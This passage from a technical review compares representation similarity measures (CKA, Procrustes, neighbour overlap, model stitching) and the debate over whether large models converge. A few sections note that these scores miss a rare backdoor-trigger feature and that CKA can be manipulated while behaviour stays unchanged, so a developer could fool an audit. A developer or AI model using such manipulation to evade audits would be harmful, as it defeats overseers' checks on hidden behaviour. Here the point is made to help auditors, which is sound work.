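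Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated the effect with random matrices. They kept one matrix at 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions and widened the other from 10 to 250,000 dimensions. By the formula, ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71, although neither matrix contains information about the other.

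They then compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans, so that each was paired with the wrong picture, barely lowered ordinary CKA. The brain regions also differed in size, from an average of 112 measurement points in one face-selective area to 997 in the primary visual cortex. If the scans were pure noise, the formula would give chance levels of about 0.37 and 0.76 for these two regions against a very wide network layer. The larger region would therefore look about twice as similar to the layer only because it has more measurement points.

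The derivation shows where the inflation comes from. The whole numerator for unrelated layers consists of diagonal entries, which are positive in every layer because they compare each input with itself. *Debiased CKA* sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. If K is XXᵀ with its diagonal removed, the centred entry for two different inputs i and j is

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rowᵢ + columnⱼ)/(n − 2) + total/((n − 1)(n − 2))

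where rowᵢ, columnⱼ and total are sums over the entries of K. The score is the cosine between the two centred tables, as in ordinary CKA, except that it can now be slightly negative. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments it stayed near zero for random matrices and for shuffled scans. With the scans in the right order, it was slightly positive for early visual regions and near zero for some later ones. For recordings of the brain's magnetic fields it found no similarity at all, even where ordinary CKA had looked respectable.

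Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that this fixes only half of the problem. Debiased CKA corrects for having a limited sample of inputs. If researchers also record only some of the neurons, it comes out too low, because the denominator still contains products of each neuron with itself. For Q recorded neurons in each layer, and assuming that all neurons have the same variance, the true score shrinks by a factor of about

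1 / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

Two perfectly aligned layers would score only 0.40 if their effective dimensionality were 300 and only 200 neurons were recorded. Murphy and colleagues had taken the score of zero for random matrices as evidence that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of neurons. That test could not have revealed the shrinkage, because the shrinkage multiplies the score by a factor, and zero times any factor is still zero.

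Chun and colleagues' estimator also leaves out the products of a neuron with itself. They tested it by splitting the electrodes in one region of a monkey's brain into two groups, which should have a true CKA of 1 on average. Their estimate came close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the older estimates were far too low. The extra correction matters less for artificial networks, since researchers can usually record every neuron in a layer. It matters more when they save memory by computing CKA on a random subset of the neurons.

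Debiasing removes inflation from small samples, but not similarity that both layers owe to the inputs themselves.

### One missing feature in a hundred

Even with unlimited data, CKA and Procrustes are poor at detecting the loss of a single feature. Suppose a layer represents 100 uncorrelated features with equal variance, each along its own direction. A second layer represents 99 of them in the same way and lacks the last one. When layers share their main directions like this, both scores reduce to sums over the features' variances. If the missing feature has variance v and the first layer's variances are λ,

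CKA = √(1 − v² / Σλ²)

Procrustes similarity = √(1 − v / Σλ)

With 100 equal variances, both are √0.99, or about 0.995. CCA is even less informative because it averages over the dimensions of the narrower layer. The wider layer contains all 99 of them, so the score is 1.

Now suppose the first layer has one feature with a variance of 100, and 100 features with a variance of 1. The second layer lacks one of the small ones. Procrustes similarity rises to √(199/200), or 0.9975, and CKA to √(10,099/10,100), or 0.99995. CKA is closer to 1 because it squares the variances, which gives the large feature 10,000 times the weight of a small one instead of 100 times.

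Features that matter for safety may be much smaller than this. Suppose one layer has a feature for a backdoor trigger, a hidden phrase that makes the model switch to harmful behaviour. The feature is active on 1 input in 10,000, while the other 100 features are each active on half of the inputs, all with the same strength. The variance of the trigger feature is then about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for each of the others. If the second layer is identical except that it lacks this feature, Procrustes similarity is 0.999998, and CKA differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion. A sample of 5,000 inputs has a 61% chance of not containing the trigger at all, in which case both scores are exactly 1.

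Choosing inputs so that half of them contain the trigger raises the feature's variance, but only to the level of the other features, and the scores go back to 0.995. An auditor who wants to know whether a new model has the trigger feature therefore has to test for it directly.

### Tests against probes and behaviour

A drop of half a percentage point would be hard to notice, because networks that differ only in seed already differ by more than that. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much damage each score fails to detect because of this variation between seeds. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance between the damaged and original layers exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. They also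 tracked how well a probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA detected the damage. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity, did best on this test. But it did worst on a test of the opposite ability, ignoring differences that do not matter. Ding and colleagues compared layers within and between BERT models with different seeds. Projection-weighted CCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two models than between the seventh layer of one model and any other layer in that model.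 CKA distinguished the matching seventh layer from the fourth or tenth, while Procrustes could distinguish only layers at least four or five apart.

Neither test is entirely fair, since some differences between seeds do affect behaviour. So the researchers also compared many networks with a reference network and checked whether those whose representations differed most from the reference's also differed most in performance. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

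| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
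| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The misleading pairs come from a test where two sentences share most of their words but one does not follow from the other. The 100 models in that row performed alike on ordinary data, but their accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three scores, computed only on ordinary sentences, partly tracked these differences in accuracy. Projection-weighted CCA tracked them best, so part of its sensitivity to seeds reflected real differences in how the models behave.

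The last two rows matter more for auditing, because an auditor wants to know whether a new model will behave like an old one in unfamiliar situations. No score helped much in predicting this. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models may have differed too little in accuracy for any score to detect the difference, or that varying both seeds at once made the task harder. Image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs gave similarly low values, 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

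On average, Procrustes did slightly better than the other measures in the language model tests, mainly because it never did much worse than them. Klabunde and colleagues also describe a comparison in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers to change their behaviour. Both Procrustes and CKA tracked those changes more closely than CCA measures did.

### Changing the score without changing the network

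CKA can also make the opposite error and show a large difference when the network's behaviour has hardly changed. If we return to the layer with 100 equal features, multiply one feature's activations by 100, and divide the next layer's weights for that feature by 100, the output is unchanged. But the enlarged feature now has a variance of 10,000, so CKA between the original and altered layers is 0.10 and Procrustes similarity is 0.20. Only CCA, which is unaffected by such rescaling, still gives 1.

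Activity that the network never uses can have the same effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that when one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong random noise, CKA falls to about √(k/n) at most, where k is the number of shared dimensions and n is the number of inputs. For 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1.

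Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied a more general change, in which some of the inputs move together. Suppose a copy of a layer differs from the original in only one way: a fraction ρ of the inputs, called S, stays in place, and all the others shift by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the copy and the original approaches

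ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √γ

where x is an input's activation vector in the original layer and γ is that layer's effective dimensionality. The formula holds for any direction. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the shift has no effect on the rest of the network.

With a single outlier, ρ is 1/n. If there are 10,000 inputs, the effective dimensionality is 100 and the outlier began at a typical distance from the average, CKA approaches 0.001, although the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another. Procrustes similarity would also fall, approaching 1/√n, or 0.01. Outliers can also inflate CKA when two layers share them. Davari and colleagues cite a finding that the high similarity among the later layers of large image classifiers came from a few dominant images with similar characteristics. Researchers can check for this by removing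 the inputs with the largest activations and recomputing the score.

In another experiment, the researchers started with an image classifier that was 85.9% accurate and computed CKA between every pair of its layers. They then trained it further to match a chosen pattern of CKA scores while giving the same answers as before. They could make all the layers look alike, with an accuracy of 85.5%, or all different, with 85.4%. They also produced maps of scores that resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, and accuracy never fell below 85.3%. In the network whose layers all looked alike, training had moved the representations of some images in one category far away from the rest. Their theorem describes this same method, although the training objective did not specify it.

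A developer who wanted two models to look similar or different by CKA in an audit could probably arrange it. Davari and colleagues recommend particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models. They say they do not mean to discredit CKA in general, because some of these changes may rarely occur in practice. For instance, the scores in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test came from networks that nobody had manipulated.

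Other harmless changes also affect CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA can fall even if two layers rank all the distances between inputs in the same order. This result matters in the debate about whether large models converge.

### What a layer score can support

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) defend these scores in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* by asking what another part of the network could read from a layer. They take a target, which assigns a number to each input, such as 1 for pictures of animals and 0 for everything else. In each layer, they find the weighted sum of neurons that best predicts the target, with a penalty on large weights, and measure how well the two layers' predictions agree. The average agreement over many random targets, rescaled to a maximum of 1, is exactly linear CKA.

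A high CKA score means that the two layers would support similar predictions on average over all possible targets. The score is therefore informative about function, provided that what a weighted sum can read out is a reasonable guide to what later layers use. The penalty also explains why CKA emphasizes high-variance features, since a feature with little variance needs large weights to influence the prediction, and the penalty discourages large weights.

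The average can be high even when the layers' agreement on a particular target is zero. In the example with 99 shared features, suppose the target is the feature that the second layer lacks. It can be predicted well from the first layer but not at all from the second, so their agreement on it is zero, although CKA is 0.995. Harvey and colleagues show how to calculate the agreement for the best and the worst possible target. The worst case is of limited use because it can also be zero for a target that neither layer represents. They also suggest choosing a specific target in advance when researchers have a hypothesis to test. For a safety-relevant feature, this is more informative.

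Procrustes distance is stricter than this average. Harvey and colleagues prove that if it is small, the two layers' predictions must be close on average, but the reverse holds only for layers with low effective dimensionality. A small Procrustes distance is therefore better evidence than a high CKA score that two layers are nearly interchangeable for linear probes.

Both scores suit questions about whole layers, such as which layers of two networks correspond, whether widening a network changes its representations, or which layers fine-tuning altered most. Answering these questions involves comparing one score with another, which is safer than interpreting a score by itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning. A CKA score of 0.8 does not mean that the layers share 80% of their features or that a direction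 taken from one would have the same effect in the other.

Under some conditions, similarity between layers may imply that individual neurons match. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activity into another's exactly at two neighbouring layers, then every neuron whose nonlinearity the task really uses has its own counterpart in the other network, up to scale. For ReLU, a common nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, the proof relies on the kink at zero. A linear map cannot remove or move a kink, so if the networks still agree after the nonlinearity, their kinks must be in the same places.

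The theorem requires much more than a high CKA score, since CKA can be 0.995 when no exact map exists. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, in which many neurons still match approximately when the maps have small errors. It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts for only 1–5% of GPT-2's neurons, so either linear maps between the GPT-2 models they compared fit too poorly for these results to apply, or the task does not require a network to have most of those neurons.

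## Do large models converge? A dispute about chance levels

Researchers also use layer scores to support claims about neural networks in general. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training goal and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either will come to represent that world. If so, as models improve, features found in one model should become easier to find in others. Four papers from 2026 dispute the evidence, and they disagree mostly about chance levels and sample sizes.

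### Counting shared neighbours

The main evidence comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model processes the images and a language model processes the captions. For each image, one finds the k images closest to it in a layer of the vision model, and for its caption, the k captions closest to it in a layer of the language model. Suppose the vision model places a photograph of a lighthouse near photographs 12, 80 and 311, and the language model places its caption near captions 12, 80 and 542. The two models then share two of three neighbours. *Neighbour overlap* is the average of this share over all inputs:

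overlap = average over inputs of (neighbours found in both models) / k

This measure works for layers of any width and needs no map between them. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and reported the highest score over all pairs of layers.

The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. But the overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, meaning that they shared at most 1.6 of 10 neighbours on average. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

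They also gave a theoretical argument about contrastive learners, which learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under idealized conditions, the dot product of two observations' activation vectors approaches, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than by chance. If images and captions both preserve everything about the events they record, this logarithm is the same for both, so a learner trained on images and one trained on captions arrive at the same similarities. Real images and captions leave things out. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture.

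### How width and depth raise the scores

Gröger and colleagues objected that larger models can score higher without being any more similar. One reason is that the chance level of CKA rises with width. For n inputs and d equally variable dimensions, it is d/(n + d). The models in this debate have between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per input, which would give chance levels from 0.16 to 0.89 by this formula. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on width. For k neighbours, it is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here.

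Width also inflates the scores of layers that really are similar. If s is the score that two equally wide layers would get with unlimited inputs, the calculation behind d/(n + d) gives a measured score of about

(d + ns) / (d + n)

With s = 0.25 and eight dimensions per input, the measured score is 0.92.

The other reason is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and models with 40 and 60 layers have 2,400. Gröger and colleagues show that if chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, the highest of M such scores averages at most μ + 3σ√(ln M), even if the pairs of layers are related. In simulations with unrelated layers, the highest CKA score rose as the number of layers per model grew from 2 to 128.

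To correct for both effects, they convert each score into a *calibrated score*:

calibrated score = (observed − c) / (maximum − c), or 0 if the observed score is below c

Here c is approximately the 95th percentile of the scores after shuffling the inputs, and the maximum is 1 for CKA and neighbour overlap. For a single pair of layers, c is close to the chance level. If we put d/(n + d) and the measured score above into the formula, we get back s, so the correction works as intended.

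When the reported score is the highest over many layer pairs, each round of the shuffled baseline must also take the highest score over those pairs, as in the maximum-statistic test for units. Each round must use the same shuffle for all layers of the second model. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result still left some inflation in the simulations.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability ranking.

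| Score | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row covers only four vision models, because its calibration takes much more computation.

Calibration removed much of the increase in similarity with capability, but all 204 pairs remained significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. The correlation of 0.45 is still positive, though it is a rough estimate because the 204 pairs share only 12 language models from three families.

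Gröger and colleagues also used a version of CKA that counts only inputs very close to each other, which makes it sensitive to the exact distances between neighbours. Its raw scores were near 1, but for most pairs of models they were no higher than chance. The researchers therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

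### How calibration can hide a trend

Shi and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the highest score can remove a trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because their effective dimensionality differs. The highest shuffled score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level. If the highest real score comes from other layers, the formula subtracts the chance level of the wrong pair of layers.

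For example, suppose a small language model has two layers. The first has a true similarity of 0.5 to a vision model and a chance level of 0.2, so its measured score is 0.6. The second has no true similarity but a chance level of 0.5. The highest score in the search is 0.6, and the highest in the shuffled searches is about 0.5, so the calibrated score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. In a larger model, the first layer has a true similarity of 0.55 and the same chance level, but the second layer's chance level is 0.6. The highest score rises to 0.64, but the calibrated score falls to (0.64 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.1, even though the larger model is more similar to the vision model. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

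Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA score, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
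| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the measured score. In Pythia, the measured score grew almost four times as fast as the calibration threshold, and the trend remained after calibration. The LLaMA-1 reversal is the most striking result, but it comes from only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

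Comparing layers chosen in advance avoids the search. At the middle and last layers, calibration left the direction of the CKA trend unchanged in all four families. But the trends, including the neighbour-overlap trend that survives calibration, can depend on how researchers prepare the activations. The usual procedure caps extreme activation values before comparing inputs. Without the cap, the trend at BLOOMZ's middle layer reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

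The two studies also disagree about debiased CKA. Its chance level is zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should hardly affect its trend. Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues reported a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi's study followed model size within each family and Gröger's pooled the families, but it is unclear whether this difference explains such a large gap.

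The shuffled search is still a valid test of whether two models are related at all, but its threshold is not necessarily the right amount to subtract when comparing one model with another. The weaker CKA trend is therefore poor evidence against global convergence. The results at fixed layers do not establish convergence either, and Shi and colleagues conclude only that the question remains open.

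### Searching for neighbours among millions

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the score that survived calibration. In a set of 1,024 images, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours may not resemble it much, because the set contains nothing closer. Two models could agree on many neighbours just by separating vehicles from buildings.

The researchers kept the 1,024 original inputs but looked for their neighbours in sets of up to 15 million image–caption pairs. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, neighbour overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. In a large set, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars photographed in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions that name the same model of car. Overlap stayed stable when k grew with the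 set, always equal to 1% of its size. On a set of a million pairs, more capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision model when k was 1% of the set, but not when k was 10.

Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. Adding inputs while keeping k fixed brings each input's k nearest neighbours closer to it, so the score depends on finer distinctions. In their tests, k = 10 and k = 100 gave median overlaps within 4% of each other whenever the neighbours made up the same share of the set. A drop from 0.135 to 0.008 therefore does not mean the earlier measurement was wrong.

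But a larger set does not lower the overlap between every pair of models. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the large sets. Shi and colleagues found that Pythia models that differed only in seed lost almost no overlap as the set grew. The collapse in overlap between vision and language models is thus good evidence that they match on broad categories but much less on fine distinctions.

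Short captions explain only part of this disagreement. When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for a set of labelled photographs, agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA was 83–92% of its value between two vision models, but the corresponding figure for RSA, which compares the full ordering of distances, was only 51–58%. CKA gives the higher figure because it is dominated by a few high-variance directions, which mostly separate broad categories.

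The rise in overlap with capability may also have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including newer ones. The newer models did not continue the rise when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but they partly continued it on two measures of text prediction and common sense. All these comparisons used versions of DINOv2 as the vision model, so the vision model could be limiting the overlap rather than the language models.

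### The same neighbours at different distances

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole set and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing the two scores cannot show which difference matters. They therefore designed a score that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances. It measures the share of links that appear in both models' *minimum spanning trees*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length.

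After calibration, this score generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. Across the 204 model pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

Shi and colleagues found a simpler explanation for most of the agreement. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The tree score is therefore largely another measure of neighbour overlap, with k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but the number of these matches had no established trend with model size.

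You and colleagues then brought distances back in. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|ln a − ln b| / τ)

where a and b are the distances in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. A smaller τ makes the score stricter. If the two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. At these settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted value, and the tree score fell almost equally fast.

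A smaller τ lowers the weight of every imperfect match, so some fall was inevitable. The growth with model size also weakened, which is more informative. This supports, without relying on CKA, the Aristotelian claim that models agree more on which points are neighbours than on how far apart they are.

### From shared neighbours to individual features

None of these scores can show whether two models share a particular feature. Like CKA, neighbour overlap is unaffected by rotations, so it can be 1 even if no neuron in one layer matches a neuron in the other. A sample of 1,024 inputs is also likely to miss a feature as rare as the backdoor trigger described earlier.

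A low overlap is equally inconclusive. In the car example, both models represent the feature "car", and a probe for cars could work well in each. The models share no neighbours because one arranges cars by pose and the other by make.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, came closer to testing whether models share features. They trained SAEs on 30 sets of activations from vision models, language models and models trained on both images and text, then matched the latents of each pair one to one. The total similarity of the matched latents was typically thousands of standard deviations above a baseline in which they shuffled the inputs and repeated the matching. The dictionaries are therefore related, but a small group of strong matches could produce this result even if most latents had no counterpart.

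Neighbour overlap was also usually higher between the SAEs' latent activations than between the original activations, especially when comparing a vision model with a language model. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that models represent the same attributes of an object but give them different strengths. For example, two models could both represent a picture as showing a red car, while colour affects the distances more in one than in the other. This would explain why neighbours match better than distances do, but researchers would have to check the matched latents individually to confirm it.

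Even a perfect match in activity does not establish what two latents represent. Suppose both are active on wolves and on some huskies. Each might represent wolves and activate on huskies by mistake, or it might represent a category that includes both animals. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance cannot solve it. The paper suggests a more active analysis based on tasks. Researchers can do this by changing the latents' activity and observing the effect on later layers.

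## Model stitching

*Model stitching* feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs. CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap compare two layers' activations without testing whether a network can use them. Stitching measures a gain or loss in accuracy, which is easier to interpret than a CKA score. But stitching succeeds far more easily than its early users assumed, even between networks that respond to entirely different properties of their inputs.

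### The procedure

1. Take two trained networks and freeze their weights. One is the *sender* and the other is the *receiver*.
2. Choose a layer in each. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Insert a small connecting layer, the *connector*, between the two parts and train only the connector.
4. Measure the combined network's accuracy on new inputs and compare it with the receiver's own.

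If a(x) is the sender's activation vector for input x, and R stands for the receiver's remaining layers, the stitched network computes

R(M a(x) + c)

where training sets the matrix M and the constant vector c. Most studies use a linear connector of this kind. In image networks, which have an activation vector for each position in the image, it applies the same M at every position. The *stitching penalty* is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's.

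There are two main ways to train the connector. *Task training* adjusts M and c until R(M a(x) + c) gives the correct label as often as possible. *Direct matching* ignores the labels and makes the connector reproduce b(x), the receiver's own activations at the chosen layer, by minimizing the average of

‖M a(x) + c − b(x)‖²

This is ordinary least squares and has an exact solution. If M can only be a rotation or reflection, this becomes the Procrustes problem again.

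Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared task training with direct matching in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, using pairs of image networks that differed only in seed. With task training, stitched ResNet-20 networks kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers and 80% of it at the worst one, whereas accuracy collapsed at several layers with direct matching. A directly matched connector can reproduce most of the receiver's activity and still miss a small part that the later layers need. Task training concentrates on that part, which seemed a good reason to prefer task training.

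### The early results

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching. Their receiver was AlexNet, which had an error rate of 43% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. They replaced its first layers with layers from three other networks. One had also learned ImageNet, one had learned to recognize scenes from a dataset called Places, and one had learned both. Without a connector, the error was above 99%. With a task-trained connector, it was much lower:

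| AlexNet layers replaced | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First three | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| First five | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and largely interchangeable, while later ones are more specific to the task.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) stitched together networks trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They tested every layer and found penalties of at most about 3 percentage points. They also stitched networks that had learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, with labels used only for a final classifier, into an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with penalties of up to 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA varied between 0.35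 and 0.9 from layer to layer, although the penalty never exceeded 3 points. They argued that CKA was sensitive to differences that don't matter for the task. For example, unused random activity lowers CKA, but a connector can filter it out.

Some penalties were negative, meaning that stitching improved the network. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one but not the reverse. Bansal and colleagues took all this as support for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations and better networks learn better versions of them.

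### Late layers that fit early ones

These studies mostly stitched corresponding layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tried every combination of layers between 16 small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, which gave 256 ordered pairs of networks. A sender's layer fitted almost every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, so a layer near the end of one network could replace one near the beginning of another. The researchers had expected each layer to fit one or two layers at a similar depth.

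Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Late layers might preserve much more detail about the image than researchers had assumed. Or the connector might produce activations that never occur in the receiver on real images but still lead it to the right category. They measured how far the connectors' outputs were from the receiver's normal activations, but the result was inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found strong evidence for the second explanation in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. For each receiver layer, they trained a detector to tell the layer's normal activations from those produced by unrelated images, then ran it on the connectors' outputs. In most cases, the detector could separate the outputs of task-trained connectors from normal activations almost perfectly. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the connector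 started as the identity map, which reproduces the receiver's activations exactly, and task training moved it away. Directly matched connectors produced normal activations whenever the stitched network was accurate.

Balogh and Jelasity also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test between seeds and added an easier version, in which each layer should be most similar to itself. They used ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, and counted how often each score picked the right layer:

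| Score | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, task-trained connector | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy, directly matched connector | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Closeness of the direct match | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

Near-ties probably explain part of the failure in the first row. If nearly every layer stitches at close to full accuracy, which one ranks first depends on tiny differences. Even so, a score with that many near-ties can't be used to tell which layers correspond.

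### Stitching colour into shape

The most damaging experiments come from Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network on handwritten digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, where only shape predicted the label, and another on plain coloured squares, where only colour did. They then stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

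The colour network might pass on traces of the digit's shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained and tested the connector on plain squares, with a receiver that had learned only greyscale digits. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99% on digits.

They then tested stitching without a sender. For each of the ten categories, they drew one random vector and made 6,000 noisy copies of it. This clustered noise also stitched into a digit network with no loss of accuracy. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which gets 76% on real photographs, clustered noise gave an accuracy of only 4–5% when stitched in before either of the first two blocks of layers, but 97% before the third and 100% at every later point.

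In the tests with plain squares and noise, the connector learned a different task from the receiver's. In an ordinary stitching study, the two tasks would have to be the same. The first experiment did not have this problem, because every image contained both cues and both networks could solve the task.

### What the connector has to achieve

Some linear algebra explains these results. Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters, one for each category, with centres s₁ to s₁₀, and no centre is a weighted sum of the others. Choose any ten activation vectors r₁ to r₁₀ that the receiver's later layers assign to categories 1 to 10. Then there is always a matrix M for which

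M sₖ = rₖ for every k

With this connector, the stitched network gives the right answer for every input close enough to its cluster's centre, whether shape, colour or a random number generator produced the clusters.

The connector can even swap the categories. If M sends each sₖ to rₖ₊₁, the receiver classifies every 7 as an 8. Smith and colleagues trained such connectors by stitching a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, and the connectors worked well, especially in later layers. When the researchers instead made the random clusters noisier and so harder to separate, accuracy fell. Late layers of a classifier tend to cluster inputs by category, which probably explains why Hernandez and colleagues could stitch them into almost anything.

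When the stitch comes just before the receiver's last layer, the receiver hardly matters. All that remains of it is a matrix W with one row per category, so the stitched network computes W(M a(x) + c). If the rows of W are linearly independent, any matrix with one row per category can be written as WM for some connector matrix M. The connector can therefore turn the stitched network into any linear classifier of the sender's activations, which makes the stitch a linear probe of the sender. A random W would work just as well. When Smith and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network into a birdsong classifier, this was the only place where the stitched network's first guess was right more often than the receiver's (88% compared with 78%).

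Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a more general account. Let V be a set of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones. Let H(Y | Z) be the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve when predicting the label Y from the layer Z, and H(Y) the lowest loss without seeing the layer. The *usable information* in the layer is

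I(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

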